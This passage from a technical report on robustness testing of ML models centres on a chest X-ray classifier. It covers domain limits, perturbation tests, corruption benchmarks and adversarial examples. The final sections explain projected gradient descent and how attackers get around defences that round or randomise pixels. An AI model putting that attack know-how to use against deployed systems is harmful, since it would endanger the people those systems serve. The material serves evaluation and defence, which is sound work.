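The draft's main example is a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. The producer can test its in-domain robustness with distant background voices, a poor microphone, a corrupted audio file, and technical terms borrowed from English, which are atypical but have become part of German. Austrian German is outside the domain because some of its words and pronunciations differ. The producer can still test the recogniser on Austrian speakers to show users what will happen if they try it, without claiming that the product suits them. The producer may test Austrian German alone, add Swiss German,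 or aim to include every form of German spoken outside the intended domain.

For the X-ray model, an X-ray of an adult with a pacemaker would be an in-domain test, and one of a 15-year-old would be out-of-domain. A poor result on the adult means the model failed under conditions it was meant to handle, while one on the 15-year-old shows the producer how serious it would be if a hospital ignored the age limit.

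The draft doesn't always distinguish between domain and distribution, so two producers could follow it and classify the same test differently. It expands OOD as "out-of-distribution" but explains the term through domains, and it includes under OOD robustness any conditions where the data are "distributed differently". The recogniser meant for equal numbers of men and women therefore becomes an OOD case when 80% of the speakers are men, even though every speaker is inside the domain and only the proportions have changed. Elsewhere, the draft puts robustness to distribution shift in its subclause on in-domain assessment. Its rule for performance drops compares in-domain with out-of-domain data, but one of its examples is added noise, which is in-domain in the German example.

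They can avoid this by going back to the boundary conditions. If the conditions state only who may use the recogniser, a changed mix of men and women is a distribution shift within the domain, and the producer is responsible for any loss of performance. If the conditions also require that between 40% and 60% of the speakers be men, a service where 80% are men falls outside them and the producer has given a warning, although the test would be the same in both cases.

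### How much of the domain the tests reach

EASA holds that good data requires a correct and complete definition of the operational design domain (ODD). Writing about systems that prevent mid-air collisions, Stefani (2026) says that applicants for certification must demonstrate the "completeness" of the ODD. Counting combinations of attribute values is one simple way to look for gaps in the test data.

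The five attributes of the X-ray model have 4, 3, 4, 2 and 2 values, so there are $4\times3\times4\times2\times2=192$ combinations. One combination is women aged 75 or over, scanned at low exposure with detector B on a portable machine. If the test images were spread evenly, each combination would have about five, and only one of those would show an ill patient, which is too few for the producer to estimate sensitivity.

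Software testers often settle for pairwise coverage, which requires every pair of values from two different attributes to occur somewhere in the tests. Age and exposure form $4\times3=12$ pairs, age and detector 16, and so on. Over all ten pairs of attributes this gives

$$12+16+8+8+12+6+6+8+8+4=88$$

pairs. Each combination contains ten pairs at once, so a small set can include all 88. At least 16 combinations are necessary, because there are 16 pairs of age and detector and each combination contains only one of them. With a careful choice, 16 are also enough.

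The other 176 combinations remain untested. The five attributes form 252 triples of values, and 16 combinations can contain at most 160 different ones, so at least 92 triples never occur in the tests. The model might fail, for example, on low-exposure images of patients over 75 from portable machines. The tests might include a low-exposure portable image of a 30-year-old, a low-exposure image of an 80-year-old from a fixed machine, and a portable image of another 80-year-old at normal exposure. The model could pass all three, and the producer would not discover the problem. This triple is likely in practice, because the patients whom staff scan in bed are often old and frail.

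Pairwise coverage became popular because many faults in ordinary software depend on just one or two settings. There is less reason to expect this of a neural network, which computes its output from all the pixels together.

Even full coverage would show only that the test set contains the values. If the test set is evenly spread, a pair such as "detector D, 75 and over" has about 12 ill patients. If the model finds 11 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 65% to 99%. The count also leaves out differences within a band, such as between exposures of 71% and 89%, and every attribute that the producer did not list, such as old lung scars.

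Some combinations may not exist. If the manufacturer sells detector D only for fixed machines, one pair and 24 combinations drop out, leaving 87 pairs and 168 combinations. The producer should explain why it removed them, because otherwise an outsider can't tell whether they were impossible or just inconvenient to test.

### Telling the deployer

Producers often tell hospitals about these conditions in a model card, which *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed. The card lists the intended uses and users, the uses that are out of scope, and the factors that may affect performance. These factors are groups of people, the instruments that captured the input, and the environment. The card also reports results for each factor separately and for combinations of factors. For the X-ray model, it would give the sensitivity for each detector, for each age group, and, where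 the test set is large enough, for each age group on each detector.

Partnership on AI's *3.4.2.3 Evaluation* draws on this proposal. It asks developers to name the contexts for which a model is inappropriate and to explain how they built the test set. One of its sample questions for the wider system is what performance to expect on data with a different distribution.

Model cards are voluntary, but Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which takes effect in phases, will require providers of high-risk systems to disclose part of this information. The X-ray model would probably count as high-risk because it is medical software. In the instructions for use, providers will have to state the system's intended purpose and the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that they tested and that deployers can expect. They must also describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect that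 level. A hospital would thus learn how far sensitivity falls at low exposure.

The article mentions metrics only in connection with accuracy, so a provider has some freedom in how it expresses robustness, which Article 15 requires separately. Sector regulators may set more specific rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for aviation in response to the section of the Act that contains both articles.

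### Whether a producer can make any model robust by narrowing its domain

Suppose the X-ray model's usual 180 detections among 200 ill patients consist of 165 of the 180 scanned on fixed machines and 15 of the 20 scanned on portable ones. Sensitivity is then 91.7% on fixed machines but only 75% on portable ones. The producer could collect more portable images and retrain the model, or it could delete the word "portable" from its table. Portable images would then fall outside the intended domain, and sensitivity inside it would be 91.7%, with no change to the model. By doing this for each weakness, a producer could make any model appear robust, in the extreme case by limiting the domain to images that the model classifies correctly.

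The extreme case, a domain limited to images the model gets right, fails because hospital staff can't identify those images in advance. An exclusion is useful only if the deployer can apply it without already knowing the diagnosis. Excluding portable machines meets this condition, because staff can see whether a machine is portable. It may be the right decision, since the model will miss fewer of the patients it is used on if the hospital complies.

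But the hospital may not comply. On a night shift when only the portable machine is free, someone will probably run its images through the software anyway. The AI Act calls this reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Article 9 requires providers to evaluate the risks of such misuse, and Article 13 requires them to tell deployers about circumstances in which it may endanger health. The producer therefore still needs to test the model on portable images to find out how badly it fails.

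The Act also counts promotional material as evidence of the intended purpose, so a brochure showing a bedside scan would weaken an exclusion of such scans in the manual. EASA takes a similar view of foreseeable conditions. Issue 02 lists gaining confidence that models are robust "in all foreseeable conditions" as one of the main challenges. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for, whether the evidence includes abnormal and edge cases, and how they will detect misuse after deployment.

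*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* supports a different reply, because it treats the domain as part of the claim. On that view, narrowing the domain replaces the claim "robust on fixed and portable machines" with "robust on fixed machines", and the model still fails the original claim.

The paper's case study is automated driving. California published how often human drivers had to take over from test vehicles, but the companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies. A low rate could mean a better system or easier roads, so the figures could not be used to rank the companies. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars compared their crash rates with those of human drivers, but its conclusion also depends on whether the human benchmark matches the places and conditions in which the cars drove. The paper recommends that evaluators start from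 the decision they need to make, then work out what evidence it requires. If a hospital wants the X-ray software for its wards, where all the machines are portable, a result for fixed machines doesn't help it decide.

This reply answers the logical part of the objection, but a producer can still make a narrow claim and use it to sell the product. Regulators can limit how much a producer gains by doing this. In its crash-reporting order, the US road safety regulator NHTSA defines automated driving systems to include those limited to a specific ODD, so a company can't avoid the definition by confining its cars to a few streets. Producers also have a financial reason to exclude more conditions than they need to. Partnership on AI notes that clearly stated limitations could give a developer "some liability cushion" if others misuse the model.

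A long list of exclusions can therefore shift risk to the deployer. Before buying the model, the hospital can check for this by working out what share of its patients fall within the boundary conditions. If it scans 30% of them on portable machines, the narrowed version of the X-ray model is meant for at most 70%. The producer can help by publishing the 75% sensitivity on portable machines next to the exclusion, so that night-shift staff can see the risk of ignoring it.

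## Testing with foreseeable changes to the input

The X-ray model's boundary conditions allow exposures from 70% to 130% of normal, but few of its 1,000 test images may be near either limit. The producer can fill this gap by altering existing images and checking how the model responds. This perturbation test covers changes likely to occur in clinics, such as noise, tilt and compression, but not adversarial attacks.

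### From boundary conditions to a list of changes

The producer goes through the conditions one at a time and works out how each could alter an image. It then writes a function that imitates each effect, with a strength it can adjust. For the X-ray model, the list might begin like this (all values are invented):

| Cause | Effect on the image | Simulated change | Three strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
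| Low exposure | Grainier | Photon noise | 90%, 80%, 70% of normal exposure |
| Portable machine | Tilted | Rotation | 2°, 4°, 7° |
| Patient moves | Smeared edges | Motion blur | 2, 4, 8 pixels |
| Archive compresses files | Blocky patches | JPEG compression | Quality 90, 70, 50 |

Other changes are either present or absent. For example, high pixel values mean bright in some X-ray files and dark in others, and software that ignores the difference will process some images as negatives. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer written questions about images, using 42 changes at three strengths each and 7 on-or-off changes, for a total of 133 settings. Inverting the colours lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the image. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 variable-strength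 changes did at full strength.

The strength of each change should come from measurements in the field. If 95% of the images in a hospital's archive tilt by less than 4° and 99% by less than 7°, then 4° and 7° are sensible levels to test. The archive may leave out images that radiographers rejected, in which case the range will be too narrow for software that runs before anyone checks the image.

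A radiologist should then check whether the disease is still visible in the strongest versions. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out the strongest of five levels of damage in an older collection because it often hides the object. Images in which radiologists can no longer see a lesion are better suited to testing whether the model abstains.

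How bad an image looks to a person doesn't reliably predict how hard it is for a model. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, a strong reduction in brightness lowered MMBench scores by 1.6 points, while a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered them by 8.1. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. Resampling happens whenever software resizes an image, so a producer can easily forget to include it among the changes to test. A model that passes with a change that looks severe may still fail with a milder version of it, or with other changes that look harmless.

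The four perturbations in the table give 12 single tests, 54 tests of two changes at once and 189 of three or four. Running the single tests first makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause. The producer can then test only the likely combinations, such as tilt and movement at the bedside. If tilt alone lowers sensitivity by 3 points and blur alone lowers it by 2, a loss of about 5 points for both together would be unsurprising, but a loss of 11 would mean that each makes the effect of the other worse.

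The simulation should apply changes in the order they occur. The patient moves before the detector adds noise, and the archive compresses the file last. If the simulation added the noise first, the motion blur would smooth some of it away.

### Pairs of images and separate sets

ISO's draft standard describes three types of dataset for these tests. A common dataset contains inputs similar to those expected in use, which the test software can alter automatically. Minimal pairs contain every case twice, in a normal and an abnormal condition that differ only in the property under test. Contrasted sets are two separate collections, one normal and one abnormal, which may differ in size and source as long as the tested property is the main difference between them.

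The 1,000 test images are a common dataset. Each image and a copy of it rotated by 4° form a minimal pair. The test images and a separate batch of naturally tilted images would be contrasted sets. The producer may also find real pairs in an archive, such as when a radiographer rejected a tilted image and took another a minute later.

Pairs give a more precise result because the patients are the same on both sides. Suppose (with invented figures) that rotation changes the model's output on 20 of the 1,000 images. The model no longer flags nine ill patients it had found, but it flags three it had missed. The other eight changes concern patients without tuberculosis. It now finds 174 of the 200 ill patients, so sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 87%. With $n$ ill patients, $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the standard error of this drop is

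$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{12-\frac{36}{200}}\approx 1.7\%$$

and the 95% confidence interval is 3 ± 3.4 points. If the same two sensitivities came from separate sets of 200 ill patients each, the interval would be 3 ± 6.2 points. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so the producer would need more ill patients to be sure that tilt does any harm.

Contrasted sets are still useful because producers can't get matched pairs of inputs for many real changes. For example, they can't X-ray the same patient with and without old lung scars.

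### Counting failures

The producer can score the test in two ways. It can compare performance before and after the change, which gives the 3-point drop in sensitivity. It can also calculate the share of cases that fail, which ISO's draft recommends especially for unusual conditions inside the intended domain. If any changed output counts as a failure, the rate here is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The two measures can lead to different verdicts, because 2% of all patients may include a much larger share of the ill ones, so the producer has to choose the measure and the pass mark before it sees the results.

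The 2% is an estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. A count of 20 would be unlikely if the true rate were outside this range. Because the interval extends above 3%, a result of 2% is weak evidence that the true rate is below 3%.

If no output changes, the estimated rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. With a true failure rate $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate still compatible with the result:

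$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the producer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials must be independent, which a producer can easily overlook. Ten rotated copies of one image from each of 1,000 patients make 10,000 images, but if the model handles one copy correctly, it will probably handle the other nine correctly too. For a claim about patients, $n$ is therefore closer to 1,000 than to 10,000.

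A single overall failure rate can also hide a weakness concentrated in one group of inputs. If 12 of the 20 changed outputs come from the 100 images taken on portable machines, the failure rate is 12% on those images and under 1% on the rest. ISO's draft allows producers to split results this way but requires them to justify the split, because choosing convenient groups could skew the assessment.

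### Estimating very rare failures

Some systems run so often that even tiny failure rates matter. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour, so a failure that occurs once in a million images will occur about every nine hours. To estimate such a rate with any precision by plain sampling, the producer would need about 100 failures, which would require about 100 million simulated images.

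Multilevel splitting gets an estimate from far fewer. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, apply this older technique to random perturbations of an input. They define a score $s(X)$ for each perturbed version $X$, which reaches 0 when the model fails. They then place intermediate levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$ on the way to failure, starting from $L_0=-\infty$, and split one small probability into a product of larger ones:

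$$P\bigl(s(X)\ge 0\bigr)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P\bigl(s(X)\ge L_k\mid s(X)\ge L_{k-1}\bigr)$$

Suppose the X-ray model flags images that score above 0.5, and gives one patient's image 0.8. The failure score is 0.5 minus the model's score, so it is −0.3 for the undisturbed image. The producer adds each of 1,000 random noise patterns to the image separately and keeps the 100 that lower the model's score the most. If all 100 bring the model's score to 0.74 or less, the first level is a failure score of −0.24, and the first factor is 100/1,000 = 0.1.

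It then copies the 100 patterns it kept until it has 1,000 again, and makes many small random changes to each copy. It undoes any change that raises the score above 0.74, and accepts the others by a rule that keeps each pattern as likely as it is under the original noise model. The 100 new patterns with the lowest scores set the next level. If the sixth level is the failure itself, the estimated probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 20 small changes to each copy in each round, the procedure takes about 100,000 runs of the model.

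ISO's draft also cites a hypothesis test by Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in which a network counts as robust around an input if the estimated probability of failure is below a critical level. Both methods can produce examples of failure, but an estimate of zero does not prove that there are none. The search may miss a small, isolated region of failures if the score does not fall gradually towards it.

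The result also depends on the assumed noise. A failure probability of one in a million for a single patient's image, under one kind of noise, doesn't mean that the model will fail on one patient in a million. For the X-ray software, differences between patients probably cause more errors than rare noise patterns, so the method seems better suited to cameras and other sensors that produce a constant stream of inputs.

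### Tests that need no labels

In metamorphic testing, the tester specifies how the output should respond to a given change to the input, applies the change and compares the two outputs. The comparison does not require knowing which patients are ill, so a producer can test the model on thousands of archived X-rays that have no laboratory results.

CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language-processing software, includes two tests of this kind. An invariance test checks that the output stays stable when the input changes. A directional test checks that the output moves in an expected direction, or at least not far in the opposite one. ISO's draft uses CheckList to show how a tester can generate many such cases automatically from templates, other data or another AI system.

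For the X-ray model, the producer might add a black border to the image as an invariance test. For a directional test, the producer could paste a simulated lesion into an image of a healthy lung and require the score to rise. The program that never flags anybody passes every invariance test but fails this directional test. It would pass if the producer required only that the score not fall.

A model can also be consistent but wrong, because a pair counts as a pass even if the model misses the patient both before and after the change. A producer therefore still needs labelled images to find out how many patients the model misses.

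Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, extended the comparison from pairs to sequences. In their ImageNet-P data, a photograph changes a little from frame to frame, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes:

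$$FP=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl(f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\bigr)$$

If the producer rotates 100 X-rays in 30 small steps each and the output flips 45 times, the flip probability is 45/3,000, or 1.5%. The producer should also check how many patients those flips come from, because one image with a score close to the threshold can flip back and forth at almost every step.

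In a guide to the EU's AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency (AESIA, 2025) describes how to test a system that detects false reports. The system's worst error is to classify a true report as false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. The tester selects equal numbers of true and false reports, then uses a broad, generic list of Spanish words to generate new reports from each one by randomly changing 5% of its words. The tester then examines how sensitive the system is to the changes.

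Changing 5% of the words in a 200-word complaint at random means changing ten words. This could remove a "not" or replace the name of the stolen object, and then a different output might be correct. It could also produce sentences that no one would write, so a failure might not matter in practice. Misspellings, regional expressions and synonyms would be closer to the input the system will receive. The example also has no pass mark, so a producer who follows it still has to decide how many changed outputs are too many.

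### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

The best-known perturbation test for images is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as compression.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network for images. If $E^f_{s,c}$ is the error rate of model $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

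$$CE^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 ratios. AlexNet scores 100% by definition. In 2019, the newer network ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet.

Much of that gain came from better performance on clean images, where AlexNet's error rate was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error rate before dividing. The two scores can rank networks differently. ResNet-50's corruption error for glass blur was 89%. Suppose AlexNet misclassified 80% of the blurred images on average, so that ResNet-50 misclassified about 71%. AlexNet's error rate would have risen by 36.5 points and ResNet-50's by about 47, a relative score of roughly 130%. ResNet-50 would still classify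 blurred images more accurately, but its accuracy would have fallen further. Hendrycks and Dietterich took the published relative scores as a sign that robustness itself had declined from AlexNet to ResNet.

Researchers still use the collection alongside newer ones. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) evaluates classifiers on ImageNet-C, on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$, which adds 10 corruptions, and on ImageNet-3DCC, which has 12 that imitate effects in three-dimensional scenes. The newer sets remain hard for small models. In *Later Is Better* (2026), two small image models using a technique that saves computation averaged 47% to 51% accuracy on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ at the highest severity, and 41% to 43% on ImageNet-3DCC. Under bit errors, one of the 12 corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC, their accuracy was only 15% to 17%.

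Good accuracy on clean data does not guarantee a good mCE. *uTHCD-C* (2026) applies the method to handwritten Tamil characters, with the network VGG16-BN as the reference. Under corruption, two networks with clean accuracies above 97% made 1.55 and 1.85 times as many errors as the reference, while the best network made 0.75 times as many. These values can't be compared with those for ImageNet-C, because the reference is different. Even ImageNet-C scores may not match exactly, since researchers have prepared the data in slightly different ways, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) points out.

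A single corruption can also dominate an average. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) reports what share of their accuracy video models keep under six corruptions. The most accurate model, V-JEPA 2.1, kept 87.2% on average, slightly less than a much weaker predecessor. When the average excluded elastic distortion, which warps the image, V-JEPA 2.1 kept 97.2% and ranked first. The two averages imply that it kept only about 37% under elastic distortion. A producer whose inputs never undergo such warping could leave this corruption out, but if warping could occur in use, the average would hide the most important result.

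Saxena and colleagues therefore also report the largest drop and the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B lost more than a tenth in 13 of the 133 settings on MMBench, and its largest drop was 30.5 points. They also compare each drop with the accuracy a model gains from seeing the image. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder exam-style questions, Gemma-3-12B scored 33.0% with images, 10.8 points more than without them. One mild corruption lowered its score by 9 points, about 83% of that gain.

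For a producer, the benchmark is mainly a source of methods and ready-made corruptions. Snow and frost don't occur in chest X-rays, and an average that gives 15 corruptions equal weight doesn't reflect how often each one occurs in any clinic.

### Whether simulated changes predict real ones

A test with simulated low exposure is useful only if it predicts what happens at real low exposure, which depends on how well the simulation reproduces the physical process. An X-ray detector counts photons, and a count that averages $N$ varies by about $\sqrt N$, so the noise relative to the signal is $1/\sqrt N$. At 70% of normal exposure, this ratio is $1/\sqrt{0.7}\approx1.2$ times as large. A simulation that only darkens the image leaves out this extra noise.

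The original image already contains noise. Multiplying every count by 0.7 reduces the variance from $N$ to $0.49N$, but a real image at that exposure would have a variance of $0.7N$. The producer therefore has to add noise with a variance of $0.21N$. If it added the full $0.7N$, the simulated image would be too grainy and the model would look less robust than it is.

It is riskier to infer that a model that withstands a set of simulated changes will also withstand others. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that progress on ImageNet-C would indicate general gains in robustness, because its corruptions are numerous and diverse. They discouraged researchers from training on these corruptions, partly because earlier studies had found that training networks on one type of blur did not prepare them for other types.

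Models that learn from huge collections of web images have probably already seen most of these corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found blurred, noisy and compressed images in one such collection. They designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models. When both tests used the same 16 classes, scores on ImageNet-C levelled off, while scores on the new distortions varied widely. Models with similar ImageNet-C scores can therefore differ greatly on other distortions. The comparison does not prove that exposure during training explains the good ImageNet-C scores, because the new distortions are also harder.

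If the X-ray producer trains the model on simulated low-exposure images, success on more such images still supports a claim about low exposure, but it is no longer much evidence of how the model will handle changes the producer did not think of.

A model's corruption score seems to be a rough guide to how well it handles difficult natural photographs. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an image model that was the most robust on ImageNet-C of those compared. It was slightly behind a competitor on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds. A producer who chose between these two models by their ImageNet-C scores would therefore have picked the one that was slightly worse on unusual viewpoints.

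Another comparison in the same paper shows that a simple change can do more harm on unfamiliar images. Doubling the input resolution from 256 to 512 pixels lowered the accuracy of a small conventionally trained network from 87.3% to 83.0% on ImageNet photographs and from 44.5% to 27.1% on ObjectNet. A producer who had tested the change only on familiar images would have expected a loss of about 4 points on ObjectNet, rather than the actual 17. Similarly, if the X-ray producer perturbs test images from only one hospital, it could underestimate the effect at another.

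The producer can check its simulation against real pairs of images, such as rejected images and their retakes. Suppose that simulated tilt changes the output in 2% of cases, but the output differs in 6 of 60 real pairs. That is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 20%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The simulated tilt may be too mild, or the rejected images may have had other faults as well, since radiographers reject only the worst ones. In both cases, the producer's list of changes is missing something that occurs in real images.

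### Software for the tests

Producers seldom write all the test software themselves. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 free tools on GitHub, a site where developers publish and maintain code. On 21 January 2026, five were active, meaning that the main version of their code had changed within the previous 180 days. Of the rest, 22 were inactive and one had been archived by its owner. The estimated median time until a project became inactive was 40.63 months.

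A tool's popularity did not show whether it was still active. CleverHans had over 6,400 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark or a "like", but was inactive. Owotogbe and colleagues stress that inactive software may still work well. A finished blur function, for example, may need no changes for years. But changes to other software that the tool depends on can stop it from running or alter its results. If a new version of an image library resizes pictures differently, for instance, a model's score can change even though the model has not. The study recommends recording the exact version of the tool and of everything it depends on, which also lets a producer repeat the test after an update.

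Evasion attacks, which deliberately alter an input to cause an error, made up 89.1% of the attacks that the tools supported. This partly reflects the search, which used many terms for adversarial attacks and may have missed libraries for ordinary noise and blur. But a producer that wants to simulate photon noise on a particular detector will probably have to write its own code for that part of the test.

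## The worst case: searching for failures and proving their absence

A perturbation test covers the changes the producer listed, at a few strengths, and random sampling covers typical noise. A model can pass both and still fail on some other change of the same size. The producer can search for such a change or try to prove that none exists.

### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

To define adversarial examples formally, the producer needs a limit on how far somebody may alter an input. If an image $x$ is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the permitted versions of it form a "ball" of size $\epsilon$:

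$$B_\epsilon(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^d:\ \|x'-x\|\le\epsilon\}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the change, and researchers mostly use one of two norms. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a limit of 2/255 lets every pixel lighten or darken by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a large change to a few pixels or a tiny change to all of them. If $y$ is the correct label, any $x'$ in the ball with $f(x')\neq y$ is an adversarial example.

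Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the ball:

$$RA_\epsilon(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x_i)}\mathbf 1\bigl(f(x')=y_i\bigr)$$

A single wrong answer anywhere in the ball sets that image's term to 0. The ball includes the unaltered image, so robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy. ISO/IEC's 2025 draft uses the complement of robust accuracy, the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation.

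The formula assumes that every image in the ball has the same correct label. That assumption is safe when the limit is two grey levels on a chest X-ray, but not when the limit is large enough to erase a lesion. The program that never flags anybody has a robust accuracy of 80% at any limit, so the producer should also calculate robust accuracy for ill patients alone, where that program scores zero.

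### An upper and a lower bound

Nobody can try every image in the ball. Even if each pixel's value could only go up, go down or stay the same, an image with a million pixels would have $3^{1{,}000{,}000}$ versions. The producer therefore has to settle for bounds on the worst case.

One altered image that the model gets wrong is enough to show that the model is not robust on that patient's X-ray. A search that finds nothing proves nothing, because a better search might succeed. A proof that no failure exists does settle the question in the model's favour, but a failed attempt at a proof leaves it open. Searching thus gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and proving gives a lower bound:

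$$\frac{\text{images proved robust}}{n}\ \le\ RA_\epsilon(f)\ \le\ 1-\frac{\text{images with a known failure}}{n}$$

Suppose the X-ray model misclassifies 60 of its 1,000 unaltered test images, and a search finds adversarial versions of 240 more. Robust accuracy is then at most 70%. If a proof of robustness succeeds for 610 of the remaining 700 images, robust accuracy is at least 61%, and 90 images remain undecided.

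*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives real figures of this kind. The networks classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and were trained to make proofs easier. A leading verification program had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column counts both the proved and the undecided images, which gives the highest possible robust accuracy if the program settled all the others.

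| Limit ($L_\infty$) | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |

At 2/255, the share of images proved robust is almost six points higher for the standard network, but the wide one could still be more robust. A producer who compared only the proved shares might therefore choose the wrong network. More computing time would narrow the range, but the wide network's 1,433 undecided images had already taken 1,000 seconds each, or nearly 17 days in total if run one after another.

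### Searching with gradients

The usual search on image classifiers is projected gradient descent (PGD). Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error. PGD keeps the weights fixed, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the error, and adjusts the pixels to increase it:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\Bigl(x^{(t)}+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\bigl(f(x^{(t)}),y\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the error and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which each pixel should move. The projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has moved too far to the nearest permitted value. The search starts at a random point in the ball, takes many steps, and then restarts from another point.

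A network with two inputs shows how this works. It calculates

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad \text{output}=2h_1-h_2-0.5$$

where ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The network flags the input if the output is positive. At $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$, the output is $2-1-0.5=0.5$. Near this point, it equals $x_1-3x_2-0.5$, so an attacker who wants to lower it should reduce $x_1$ and raise $x_2$. If each input may change by 0.1, one step leads to $(0.9,\,0.1)$, where the output is 0.1. The projection undoes any further step in the same direction, so the search ends without finding a failure.

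In this tiny network, 0.1 is the true minimum. In a large one, the error rises and falls irregularly across the ball, so a search can stop at a point that is only locally the worst. Restarting the search from different points reduces this risk. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems whose designers searched for failures by running 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points per image, then removed the images where they found any.

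The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of size $\epsilon$. It takes little compute but often misses failures that PGD finds. ISO/IEC's draft lists both as possible methods and sets no minimum attack strength, so a producer could follow the draft and report the result of a single step.

### How weak searches flatter a model

When a search finds no failures, the model may be robust, or something about it may stop that particular search from working. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Seven appeared robust at least partly because the attacks relied on misleading gradients. Better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

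The X-ray producer could make this mistake without meaning to. Suppose its software rounds every pixel to one of 16 grey levels before the network processes the image. A very small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves from its starting point. The producer would measure a robust accuracy close to the ordinary 94%. But the levels are 17 steps apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so a change of two steps can push a pixel across the boundary between two levels and change the network's input by 17. The rounding could therefore make some images easier to attack, even though the measured robust accuracy is high.

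An attacker can get around a defence that rounds pixels by applying the rounding when calculating the output but ignoring it when calculating the gradient. If a defence alters images at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many random alterations.

Athalye and his co-authors also list warning signs that a producer can check for without inventing a new attack. A search with many steps should succeed at least as often as a search with one. Random sampling should not find failures where a gradient search finds none. If there is no limit on how much an image can be changed, an attack should succeed on every image, because the attacker could replace a sick patient's X-ray with a healthy one. If the attack fails on any image, the search is broken, and its results at small limits can't be trusted either.

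### AutoAttack and RobustBench

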